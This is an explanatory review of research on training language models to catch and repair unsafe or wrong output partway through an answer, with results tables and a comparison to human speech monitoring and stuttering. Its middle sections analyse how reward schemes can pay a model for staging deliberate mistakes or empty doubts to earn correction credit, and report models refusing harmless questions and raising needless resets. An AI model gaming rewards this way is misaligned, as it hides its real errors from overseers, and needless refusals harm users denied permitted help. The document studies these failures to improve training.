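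The model also refused 64.0% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. This is probably because many of the points where it was trained to say "sorry" came before the answer had turned harmful. Adding 200 borderline questions to the training lowered the refusal rate to 18.0% but raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 13.2%, averaged over six kinds of test.

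### Learning to reset

All of these methods leave the bad opening in the output. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) instead gives the model a reset token, which it can write to abandon an answer and start a new one. The failed attempt stays in the context while the model writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake. The software later removes everything up to and including the token.

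The training data came from a collection that pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe answer. To decide where to place the reset, the researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the part before the cut unsafe. Qi and colleagues' random cuts, by contrast, could fall after a single word, before the answer contained anything unsafe.

Supervised training then minimised

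loss = −ln p(reset, safe answer | request, unsafe opening) − ln p(safe answer | request)

The first term of the training loss teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the second teaches it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe opening is masked from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. The training data contained 1,367 safety examples and 12,260 general ones. In early trials, an equal mixture had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

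Next came preference training, with two kinds of pair:

| Preferred answer | Worse answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The same unsafe answer, uninterrupted | Reset when the answer is unsafe |
| Safe answer, uninterrupted | Opening of the safe answer, reset, unsafe answer | Don't reset when the answer is fine |

In both kinds, the two answers share an opening, which cancels out as it does in Xu and colleagues' pairs, leaving a direct comparison between resetting and carrying on.

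The researchers started from base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so that earlier safety training wouldn't confuse the results. They compared each model with one trained on the same data without resets, using 1,033 requests designed to test safety:

| Training | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: resets | Gemma: unsafe answers | Gemma: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no resets | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
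| Supervised, with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Supervised and preference, no resets | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Supervised and preference, with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives Llama's baseline as 6.1% and its text gives 5.3%, but the results table shows 5.2% for the matched model.)

Supervised training alone had little effect. Llama reset about twice in 1,033 answers and still gave roughly 50 unsafe ones. After preference training, it reset in about half of the tests, and its unsafe answers fell by around 70% compared with the matched baseline. It reset far more often than the baseline gave unsafe answers, so many of the resets were probably false alarms.

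Some of the resets may have been responses to bad openings that the model wouldn't otherwise have written. In the paper's example, the model begins "Sure," and resets at once. None of the preference pairs favours a good start over a bad start followed by a reset, so this stage does little to train the model to open well. Xu and colleagues' data did include pairs that favour the good start.

When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening, the fully trained Llama model reset 98.9% of the time. It gave an unsafe answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the baseline.

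A reset doesn't guarantee a recovery, however. The paper reports that answers after a reset were almost always safe, but its figures contain an exception. On one set of disguised requests, unlike anything in the training data, Llama reset in 84.5% of cases and gave an unsafe final answer in 37.0% of all cases. Even if every one of the 15.5% of cases without a reset ended in an unsafe answer, the model must have reset and still given an unsafe answer in at least 21.5% of all cases.

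### Correcting one sentence instead of starting again

If three pages of good code contain one offensive comment, throwing away the whole answer is wasteful. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to make local edits instead. In one of their examples, someone asks how a good leader operates, and the answer includes the sentence "He is smart and confident". The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the faulty sentence, then writes a replace token and the new version, "They are smart and confident", before continuing the answer.

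This resembles the error repairs of Levelt's speakers much more than a reset does, because those speakers usually changed as little as they could. It is also more explicit than speech, where a listener has to work out which words a correction replaces. The model quotes the reparandum exactly, so software can find and delete it.

Sel and colleagues generated 128,000 questions and answers with Gemma 2 27B, which inserted harmful sentences into otherwise good answers and supplied the replacements. They masked each harmful sentence where it first appeared but not where it was repeated after a backtrack token, so the model still practises writing harmful text, but only as a quotation. Backtrack tokens can also be specific to a type of fault, such as racism or sexism, which lets a developer turn each type of correction up or down.

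The test used 100 answers that began well and then turned toxic partway through a sentence. Gemma 2 9B produced a harmful continuation for 52% of them after ordinary instruction training, 45% after training to reset and 9% after BSAFE. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems changed by at most half a percentage point.

The gap between 45% and 9% probably overstates the advantage of local edits. The test answers were structured like BSAFE's training data, with trouble starting in the middle of a good answer, while training for resets usually focuses on requests that are harmful to begin with. It is also unclear which method the 45% refers to, because Sel and colleagues credit it to Qi and colleagues, whose training contained no reset token.

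BSAFE's training data may also teach models to edit too narrowly. Each correction comes immediately after the sentence it replaces, so a model may not learn to fix earlier text that depends on the same mistake.

### Why imitation taught the form but seldom its use

The reset-token models were trained on over a thousand examples showing what a reset looks like and where it belongs, but after this supervised training they hardly ever produced one.

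One common explanation is that the examples don't resemble what the model writes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the probes) cites several studies in which imitation was worse than preference training at bringing out recovery, and attributes this to the difference between an expert's written corrections and the model's own reasoning. That may well be a weakness of written examples in general, but it can't fully explain the results of the reset-token study, which took its unsafe answers from the same collection in both stages and saw resets become common only in the second.

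The amount of practice each example provides seems more important. A supervised example teaches the model to reset at only one point in a bad answer, while a preference pair also makes each later token of the uninterrupted answer less probable. Training a model to say "sorry" at every position is pure imitation and worked very well, so imitation can teach a model when to use a correction if each example contains enough lessons. Tsui's fine-tuning, which greatly reduced Llama's blind spot, was also imitation, using long reasoning traces that included corrections.

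The general training data, by contrast, teach the model to carry on. If the 12,260 ordinary examples averaged 200 tokens, they would contain about 2.5 million positions where the model should carry on, compared with 1,367 where it should reset. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because a model can learn to tell harmful text from harmless text. But a model that is unsure will tend to carry on.

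The way the models chose their words may have hidden some learning, too. In the main tests, they always wrote the most probable token. With some invented figures for a moment when an answer has turned harmful:

| | Reset | Next word of the harmful answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 80% | The next word |
| After supervised training | 30% | 50% | The next word |
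| After preference training | 55% | 30% | Reset |

In this example, supervised training accounts for more than half of the increase in the reset's probability, but the reset rate stays at zero until the reset becomes more likely than the word that would otherwise come next. The main results don't include these probabilities, so it is hard to say how much of the jump from 0.2% to 49.9% comes from crossing this threshold.

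The reset token also has no meaning to the model before training. "Sorry" and "I cannot" come before refusals in a great deal of ordinary text, and Qi and colleagues were training a chat model that already refused in those words. This probably helps explain how they got such good results from 256 imitated examples. The reset-token models started as base models and had to learn a new symbol and a new behavior together.

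No study has varied these factors one at a time. The preference-trained models also received more training than the supervised ones, but the matched baseline had a preference stage too, and its results suggest that extra training alone did very little.

### From inserted text to the model's own errors

The reset-token models provide the best evidence that a model can learn from other people's bad answers to recover from on-policy errors, the ones it makes itself. Except in the test with a supplied opening, these models wrote their entire answers. More random sampling raised the baseline Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4%, but raised the rate for the model with resets only from 1.5% to 2.8%. When each model had ten tries at every request, the baseline produced at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the model with resets.

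BSAFE provides no evidence of this kind, because Sel and colleagues tested recovery only on openings supplied to the model. A successor described in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) inserts harmful passages where they fit the surrounding text, which should at least make them harder to recognize as insertions.

A model trained on written examples will probably recover somewhat less well from on-policy errors, the ones it makes itself. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own bad work more leniently than work inserted into their turn. A fixed set of examples also goes out of date during training, because the model stops making some mistakes and starts making others. *More is Less* (2025) found that preference data written by several models worked well for general tasks but poorly for safety, where models learned better from their own outputs. That study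 was about safety training in general, so it is only indirect evidence about recovery.

### Longer openings and later training

Qi and colleagues trained on openings of up to 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the probes, tested the same approach on Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens already written. The model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with 0–1.3% without recovery training. The training therefore helps beyond the lengths it covered, but its effect weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. The researchers describe an arms race in which longer training examples only move the point of failure further along.

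*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also argues that extending refusals slightly deeper into an answer won't be enough, because a harmful stretch can start anywhere. It proposes training models to recover from harmful states throughout the output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages can affect later parts of an answer than standard preference training does. Between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, staged training suppressed the harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. The measurements stop at position 128, well short of the 500 tokens at which Qi and colleagues' method struggled.

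Recovery learned this way can also disappear quickly. Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma 50 steps of further training on ordinary instructions, and its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their model kept its safety better than the original did after further training on harmless data. The two results are compatible, because a model can still refuse at the start of an answer after it has lost the ability to stop in the middle. Ordinary examples almost never break off halfway, so they train the model to continue. Developers who want to preserve the ability to recover would probably have to include recovery examples in all later training.

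## Teaching recovery by reinforcement learning

Written examples can show a model how to recover from mistakes, but somebody else usually chose those mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore practises correcting its own mistakes, including new ones that appear as it changes during training. The risk is that it learns to do whatever raises its score, which may include making a mistake in order to correct it.

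### Why a model may need its own errors

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to revise an answer in a second turn. This is easier than correcting an answer midway, but their experiments compare how well a model corrects its own errors with how well it corrects errors it didn't write. They trained one model on prewritten pairs of wrong and right answers to mathematics problems. It got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers from the model before this training, but worse at correcting its own new ones.

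Their programming results show the same thing. The original model repaired 47.3% of a set of faulty programs written by another model. Training on written pairs raised this to 59.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to a similar 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, the one trained on pairs scored 1.8 points lower on its second attempt than on its first, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 12.2 points higher.

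When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second answer, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. They had to keep the first answers close to the original model's at first, so that there were still mistakes to correct, and later add a bonus for improving on the first answer.

A model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reward. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes small models whose rewards fell towards zero under this kind of training, probably because they could hardly correct anything to begin with. Part of the proposed remedy was to teach them some correction from written examples before the reinforcement learning.

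### Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback

The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, which Sel and a partly new team presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also starts with written examples. The team calls these examples BSAFE+ because they replace the ones used for BSAFE, its earlier method of editing single sentences.

The old examples had made models worse at ordinary conversation. A model trained on them won only 28.2% of comparisons against one with standard training, as judged by a stronger model. For BSAFE+, the researchers took good answers from the model they were about to train and had a language model insert a harmful passage where it fitted the surrounding text. They then knew which tokens to remove and how the answer should continue, and the continuation was already in the model's own style. A model trained on the new examples won 49.4% of comparisons.

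The correction is also shorter than in BSAFE, where the model had to repeat the faulty sentence before replacing it. The new model writes a token naming the type of violation, then one meaning "backtrack by X tokens", then the replacement. Suppose it has just written "fold in 100 grams of ground almonds" for the guest with a nut allergy, and "ground almonds" takes up three tokens. It would write the token for a health violation, then "backtrack by 3", then "ground oats". Software removes the three tokens from what the user sees, and a small delivery buffer can stop them from ever being shown, but they stay in the model's context. When the models backtracked, this format used about 73 fewer tokens per answer than BSAFE.

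(As printed, the formula for the training examples leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input. That would teach the model to backtrack when nothing had gone wrong, so it is presumably a slip.)

After training on 300,000 such examples, the model writes its own answers and a critic grades them. The critic is another language model, which marks any violation and the tokens it covers. On 100 test cases that the researchers wrote by hand, it was right about 98% of the time. Its standards are broad. One example in its instructions changes "a man who works really hard" to "a person who works really hard". Each answer then gets one of five rewards:

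| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Backtracked over a real violation and continued well | +1 |
| Backtracked over a real violation, but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracked when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer without backtracking | −1 |

To continue well, the model has to produce text that is safe, coherent and useful. The researchers also kept training the model on the written examples during this stage, with a weight of 0.1.

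### What the training achieved

Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. One test used harmful requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the model wrote the whole answer. In the other, testers inserted harmful material partway through an answer that had started well. The figures are the shares of harmful results, from the best model to the worst:

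| Training | Model writes everything | Harmful text inserted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| BSAFE+ examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| BSAFE+ examples, then reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

All of the improvement on inserted text came from the written examples, but reinforcement learning removed most of the remaining harm in text the models wrote themselves. One would expect this if written examples mainly teach models to recover from other people's errors. The full method involved more training than the examples alone, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because reinforcement learning without backtracking barely improved on standard training.

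Preventing one trained model from producing the backtracking tokens raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 18%. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of an answer raised the rate to 7%, so the model had been making many of its repairs well after the opening words.

When the model can't backtrack, its rate of 18% is only about 6 points below the 24% it had after standard training, whereas the full method removed 23 points. The model therefore still went wrong nearly as often as before, but had become very good at taking its mistakes back. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning also made the models less likely to write something harmful in the first place, but it gives too little attention to how small that effect was for this model.

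Even with a critic that was right only 82% of the time, just 2–4% of answers to harmful requests were harmful. Scores on four tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original models'.

### What the rewards encourage

Suppose the model has just written a passage, and there is a probability p that the critic will call it a violation. If the model carries on, its expected reward is

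(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If it backtracks, and a repair of a real violation succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is

p × [q − 0.2(1 − q)] − 0.5(1 − p) = p(1.2q + 0.3) − 0.5

Backtracking is therefore the better choice when

p > 1.5 / (1.2q + 2.3)

The threshold is about 0.44 at q = 0.9 and changes little with the model's skill. Even a model whose repairs always fail should backtrack once p exceeds 0.65, because the penalty is 0.2 for a failed repair and 1 for an unrepaired violation.

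This assumes that there is only one doubtful passage, that the rest of the answer is fine if the model carries on, and that q doesn't depend on p. It also ignores the written examples mixed into the training. Training should still push a real model in roughly this direction, though the model doesn't calculate any of this.

The threshold is sensible, but the weakness is that a clean answer and a successful repair both earn +1. If repairs succeed with probability q, the expected reward for making a mistake and then trying to repair it is 1.2q − 0.2, which is 0.88 at q = 0.9 and 1 if repairs never fail. Compared with an answer that is certain to be clean, a mistake lowers the expected reward only because some repairs fail.

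This may explain the 18%. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 82 are clean, the model repairs 17, and one stays harmful. The average reward is then at least 0.98. Eliminating mistakes would raise it by at most 0.02, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to make fewer of them.

The scheme can even favour a deliberate mistake. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing an acceptable answer but can't tell when it has failed. If it writes the answer directly, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. If it first writes an obvious violation, deletes it and then writes the same answer, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.88, because the penalty for a bad answer falls from 1 to 0.2. A model that reliably notices its real mistakes doesn't need this protection, since it can repair them when they happen.

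A small charge for every repair changes this. With a charge of c, backtracking pays when p > (1.5 + c) / (1.2q + 2.3). At q = 0.9:

| Charge for each repair | Backtrack when p exceeds | Expected reward for a mistake and a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the deliberate mistake earns less than the 0.80 for answering directly, and the model should still repair nearly everything it would have repaired before. A penalty of 0.5 is too high, because the model should then leave a passage alone even when it is probably a violation. Another option is to penalize a failed repair by 1, the same as an unrepaired violation. That removes the insurance entirely and moves the threshold only to 0.45, but it gives a model that is still bad at repairs less reason to try.

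A charge can have more effect than its size suggests. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same request:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has six clean answers and two successful repairs. If repairs carry no penalty, all eight answers receive a reward of +1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding a penalty gives the clean answers an advantage of about +0.58 and the repaired ones about −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01.

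In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A penalty would therefore discourage the backtracking signal along with the mistake before it. In a group where most answers are harmful, a successful repair gets a positive advantage, but so does the harmful passage it removed. Loss masking solves this problem for written examples. Sel and colleagues mention extra penalties for reproducing harmful passages from their examples, but those wouldn't cover new mistakes. It would be better to score the tokens before and after the backtracking signal separately.

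### Training reasoning models to recover

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, avoid this by training only on what follows the mistakes they supply. They study reasoning models, where a bad start to the reasoning can easily spoil the answer. One model they tested gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests, but to only 35% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning.

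RECAP adds flawed reasoning to half of the safety training examples. For a harmful request, the model being trained starts from about 500 words of reasoning by another model that is willing to help. For a harmless one, it starts from reasoning by a model that refuses nearly everything. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model does well only if it abandons the reasoning it was given. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no flawed reasoning added.

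These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs:

| Test | Original | Same training without flawed reasoning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

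The second row is the most informative because testers supplied no reasoning there. Practice on someone else's bad reasoning helped the model even when it did all the reasoning itself. The model also became safer without the usual increase in refusals, presumably because it had also practised overcoming needless ones.

The model did worse when every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning than when only half did, because it never practised starting well. Supplying good reasoning was worse than supplying none, because the model could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning.

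RECAP models also learned to reconsider at points other than the end of the supplied text. In the test with flawed reasoning, 69% of their first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of what they wrote themselves. On disguised requests with no supplied text, they reconsidered in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the model trained without flawed reasoning.

RECAP uses errors from other models, but *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses errors made by the model being trained. During training, the streaming monitor from the Qwen3Guard project checks the model's reasoning. When it flags a problem, the system cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to and including that token. Later, the model has to continue from there, and it receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. For harmless requests, the answer must also not be a refusal. The store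 has a fixed size and discards the oldest cases first, so the model trains mostly on its recent mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET, compared it with RECAP on three models. Qwen3-8B originally answered 56.0% of disguised requests safely, compared with 82.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 80.2% after RECAP and 95.1% after Self-ReSET. The gap between RECAP and Self-ReSET was much smaller on the Llama model, at 93.0% and 94.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a stronger reasoner makes mistakes that look less like the supplied ones. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

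Self-ReSET again did much better than RECAP when the reasoning drifted towards harm so gradually that the model had trouble detecting it. It recovered in 23.5% of these cases on one model and 37% on another, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. Training on the model's own errors clearly worked better here, though even the better model failed to recover almost two-thirds of the time.

When RECAP and Self-ReSET start the model from a supplied or stored mistake, they train only on what it writes next, so the mistake itself earns no reward. *ScRPO* (2025) similarly collects the model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems, has the model analyse them and try again, and trains only on the analysis. But RECAP and Self-ReSET also include ordinary attempts that the model writes from the beginning, and reward these for the final answer alone. Bad reasoning followed by a safe answer therefore earns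 the same reward as good reasoning throughout, just as a repair earns as much as a clean answer in Sel and colleagues' scheme.

### Real corrections and staged ones

A model could stage a correction for the grader by expressing doubt without reconsidering anything, or by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it.

A model is likely to learn empty doubt when a developer rewards the appearance of good reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that earned separate rewards for right answers and for certain behaviours. Its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The guide recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is right. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) grades the reflection itself, and its first rule is that the model must not invent errors in correct steps.

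Neither fix would catch a deliberate mistake, because the model does correct it and ends with the right answer. Some rewards can encourage such mistakes. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to find defects in industrial products, gives a reflection reward only when the model corrects a wrong first judgement, so a right judgement that needs no reflection gets zero. On its own, this reward favours being wrong first, so another part of the score has to depend on whether the first judgement is right.

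There is fairly good evidence that the doubts reasoning models express are often real. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which multiple-choice answer a model would give. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, while the model went on writing as though it were undecided. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the model's preferred answer. The evidence on timing was inconsistent, so a "wait" may show that a model was unsure about the question without marking the moment it changed its mind.

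Sincere reconsideration doesn't always improve a model's answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million reasoning traces from fairly small models at many stages of reinforcement learning. The models changed strategy midway in about 6.3% of the traces and usually did worse when they did, perhaps partly because they change strategy on harder problems. The more important finding about faked reconsideration is that these changes didn't become more common during training. The training judged the models on their answers, so it gave them little reason to pretend to reconsider.

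Corrections that nobody staged can also fail. *FoE* counts a correction as fake if it changes only the wording. When researchers pointed out an early error in Qwen3-8B's first solution, 67.1% of its responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In its final solution, nearly all were fake. *Artificial Epanorthosis* argues that self-correction is genuine only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool's result or a retrieved fact. That seems too strict, because RECAP models get no such help when they answer and still end up with safer answers.

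Evidence that models make mistakes on purpose is much weaker, even where the reward would pay for it. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the total for two attempts is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. They recommend setting α above 1, so being wrong first pays better if training credits the first attempt with the whole total. Yet their model got 60.0% of first answers right both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%, so it seems to have improved the corrections without spoiling what came before them.

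In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge the argument and answer again. They acknowledge "an obvious exploit" in their reward scheme, because a wrong first answer can earn as much as a right one. The model earns 2.4 for correctly defending a right answer, and the same if its first answer and the objection are both wrong but it rejects the objection and finds the right answer. Again, the first answers didn't get worse, and the model got better at deciding whether to change them. After training, Qwen3-8B kept 88.9% of its right answers when faced with a wrong objection, up from 53.3%. But when its first answer was wrong, it accepted only 53.3% of right objections, down from 84.1%.

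Disabling backtracking is a more direct test for staged mistakes, because they then stay in the answer. If Sel and colleagues' model had learned to write violations just to delete them, it should have produced more harmful answers with backtracking disabled than it did before the training. It produced fewer (18% compared with 24%), which counts against widespread staging, at least on harmful requests. The same test would be more revealing on ordinary requests, because if a model almost never makes genuine mistakes there, any violations are more likely to be staged.

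## False alarms and excessive self-monitoring

A monitor that stops at the slightest doubt misses few errors but interrupts a lot of good speech or text, and one that waits until it is certain does the opposite. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions like this, gives names to the four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Hit | Miss |
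| Nothing is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The monitor raises an alarm when its evidence of trouble passes a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what misses and false alarms cost. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Carrying on has an expected cost of pM, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so stopping is better when

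p > F / (F + M)

If missing an error is as bad as pausing needlessly, the monitor should stop the model whenever an error is more likely than not. When the model is writing a recipe for a guest with a nut allergy, failing to notice almonds might be 99 times as bad as a needless pause, so the monitor should stop the model if there is more than a 1% chance that the recipe is dangerous.

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, because the evidence itself doesn't improve. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite a setting of Nozari's conflict monitor that caught about half of the errors in simulations and raised a false alarm for fewer than 1% of correct words. If conflict follows bell curves of the same width for correct words and errors, a 50% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would put the centres of the curves about 2.3 standard deviations apart. Lowering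 the threshold until the monitor caught 90% of errors would then produce false alarms on about 15% of correct words, which is too many for anyone to hold a conversation. Levelt's speakers may therefore have had a reasonable threshold even though they left more than half of their wrong colour names uncorrected.

### Stopping when nothing was wrong

The speaker who said "go to a red, red node" may have been about to follow "red" with the wrong noun, caught the error and gone back a word. Or the speaker's internal monitor may have wrongly flagged "node", the correct noun, and caused the same hesitation. The two cases sound identical because they differ only in what the speaker planned to say, which nobody else can observe. The monitor may also have flagged nothing, and the speaker may have repeated "red" to fill the time until "node" was ready.

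Even a low rate of false alarms could explain a fair number of hesitations. Gauvin and Hartsuiker put a day's speech at about 16,000 words, so a false alarm on 0.5% of them would mean 80 a day.

Researchers can count false alarms by asking speakers to report their own errors. Brocklehurst and Corley (2011), in *Investigating the inner speech of people who stutter*, had 64 people recite tongue twisters such as "pink bid bit pick" and type in any mistakes they noticed. In about 6,000 recitations aloud, there were only eight false alarms, where someone reported an error but the experimenter heard none. Speakers missed many more errors, as the experimenter heard about one and a half times as many wrong opening sounds as they reported. But typing a report afterwards is a deliberate judgement, and speakers may hesitate mid-sentence on much weaker evidence of an error.

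Speakers seem to adjust their threshold for flagging errors to the task. The best evidence is that they hold back more slips when a slip would be rude, and that their slips stop favouring real words when an experiment is full of nonsense words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also report that speakers intercept and repair taboo slips faster than neutral ones. In a brain-imaging study they cite, trials that could produce a taboo slip caused more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that seems to help people stop an action. A brain response that follows a mistake within about 50–150 milliseconds is also larger when mistakes are rare and smaller under time pressure.

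A speaker may hold back more slips because they have lowered the threshold, or because they are paying closer attention, which gives them better evidence and lets them catch more errors at the same threshold. False alarms could help tell these explanations apart, because they should become more common if the speaker has only lowered the threshold, but not if they are paying closer attention.

The adjustment also seems to have limits. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people correct themselves at similar rates in formal experiments and casual conversation, though one might expect more corrections in experiments.

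### Two theories of stuttering

A speaker whose threshold was always too low would keep interrupting speech that was fine. Some researchers think this happens in stuttering, in which people repeat sounds, stretch them out or are unable to start a word (a block). Their theory grew out of an earlier one in which the monitor works normally.

Postma and Kolk (1993), in *The covert repair hypothesis*, argued that disfluencies are side effects of repairing errors before saying them. Speakers plan speech slightly ahead of saying it, which gives the inner loop time to inspect the plan. If the monitor finds an error, the speaker cancels the plan, goes back to a suitable point and rebuilds it. This causes a silent block if the speaker hasn't started the word. If the first sound is already out, the speaker repeats it with each new attempt ("b-b-ball"), or may prolong it if it is a sound that can be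 held, such as "s".

Postma and Kolk applied this to all speakers' disfluencies, and suggested that people who stutter have more of them because their speech plans contain more errors. Brocklehurst (2011), in *The roles of speech errors, monitoring, and anticipation*, explains why their plans might contain more errors. Speech sounds compete for selection, and if they become active slowly, the speaker is more likely to start talking before the right sound is more active than its competitors.

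Vasic and Wijnen (2001), in *Stuttering and speech monitoring*, attributed stuttering to faulty self-monitoring. According to their vicious circle hypothesis, people who stutter focus on the wrong features of their speech, put too much effort into monitoring it and have a badly set threshold for repair. They therefore try to repair slight irregularities in timing that other speakers would ignore. Each repair makes their speech less even, which triggers another alarm and another repair.

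If this is right, people who stutter should speak more fluently when something distracts them from checking their speech. Vasic and Wijnen had 20 of them talk with no other task, while playing a computer game, and while listening for a particular word in their own speech. Both extra tasks reduced disfluencies. Brocklehurst says that in an experiment with the same tasks, which Vasic and Wijnen described in 2005, blocks fell most when people who stutter listened for the word. They also repeated more whole words during that task, but fluent speakers did too, so the task's difficulty probably caused the repetitions.

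Similar experiments have given mixed results. In one by Arends, Povel and Kolk, a visual tracking task reduced disfluencies only when the speaking task was demanding. In two by Bosshardt, mental arithmetic and repeating words made people more disfluent, perhaps because these tasks competed with planning speech as well as with checking it.

A bigger problem is that none of these studies reported how many errors people made. If distraction weakens the monitor, disfluencies should fall whether the monitor was catching real errors or mostly raising false alarms, but spoken errors should rise only in the first case. Without error counts, the improvement in fluency is compatible with either theory.

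Brocklehurst and Corley tested the theories more directly with tongue twisters. Half of their speakers stuttered, and half of the recitations were silent. A visual beat of one word every half second kept people from slowing down to avoid mistakes. In both silent and spoken recitations, those who stuttered were more than twice as likely to report a wrong opening sound and three times as likely to report words in the wrong order. Better error detection doesn't explain the difference, because both groups reported about 70% as many errors as the experimenter heard and were about equally accurate.

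People who stutter made more planning errors, as Postma and Kolk had predicted, and there was no sign that they monitored too strictly. But the number of errors in someone's silent speech was unrelated to any of three measures of how severely they stuttered. That is hard to explain if repairing such errors causes stuttering. The result also doesn't rule out the vicious circle, because the speakers reported wrong sounds and words, while Vasic and Wijnen's theory is mostly about timing.

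Both theories face broader objections. Howell and Au-Yeung argued that nobody can test for covert repairs, since they are hidden by definition. They proposed that people who stutter run out of planned speech and repeat what they have until more is ready, which requires no monitor. Nooteboom and Quené's timings also suggest that speakers rarely catch an error before starting to say it. People who stutter also often have trouble with their own names, which they are unlikely to plan wrongly.

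Brocklehurst found some support for a different cause of stuttering, the expectation of not being understood. In two experiments using speech recognition, people who stutter became more fluent on a word when feedback consistently implied that the system had recognised it, but not when feedback implied that the system had got it wrong. *An active inference account of stuttering behavior* also treats expectation as central, but still links stuttering to excessive monitoring. On this account, stuttering on a word draws attention to it, which makes stuttering on it more likely next time.

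### What needless resets cost a model

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* includes an example of a false alarm. The model refuses a request and writes that it is ending the conversation, then resets and refuses again in different words, although nothing in the first refusal needed to be taken back.

The training did little to prevent needless resets, because it discouraged them only when an unsafe answer followed. The researchers didn't try preference pairs in which a reset led from one safe answer to another.

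Each reset makes the user wait longer for text they can keep. On the safety tests, resets added about a second on average before the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second.

A small bias against the reset token removed most of these costs and left the model about as safe. Adding a bias of b to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^b, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 148:

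| Probability of a reset without the bias | Probability with a bias of −5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 87% |

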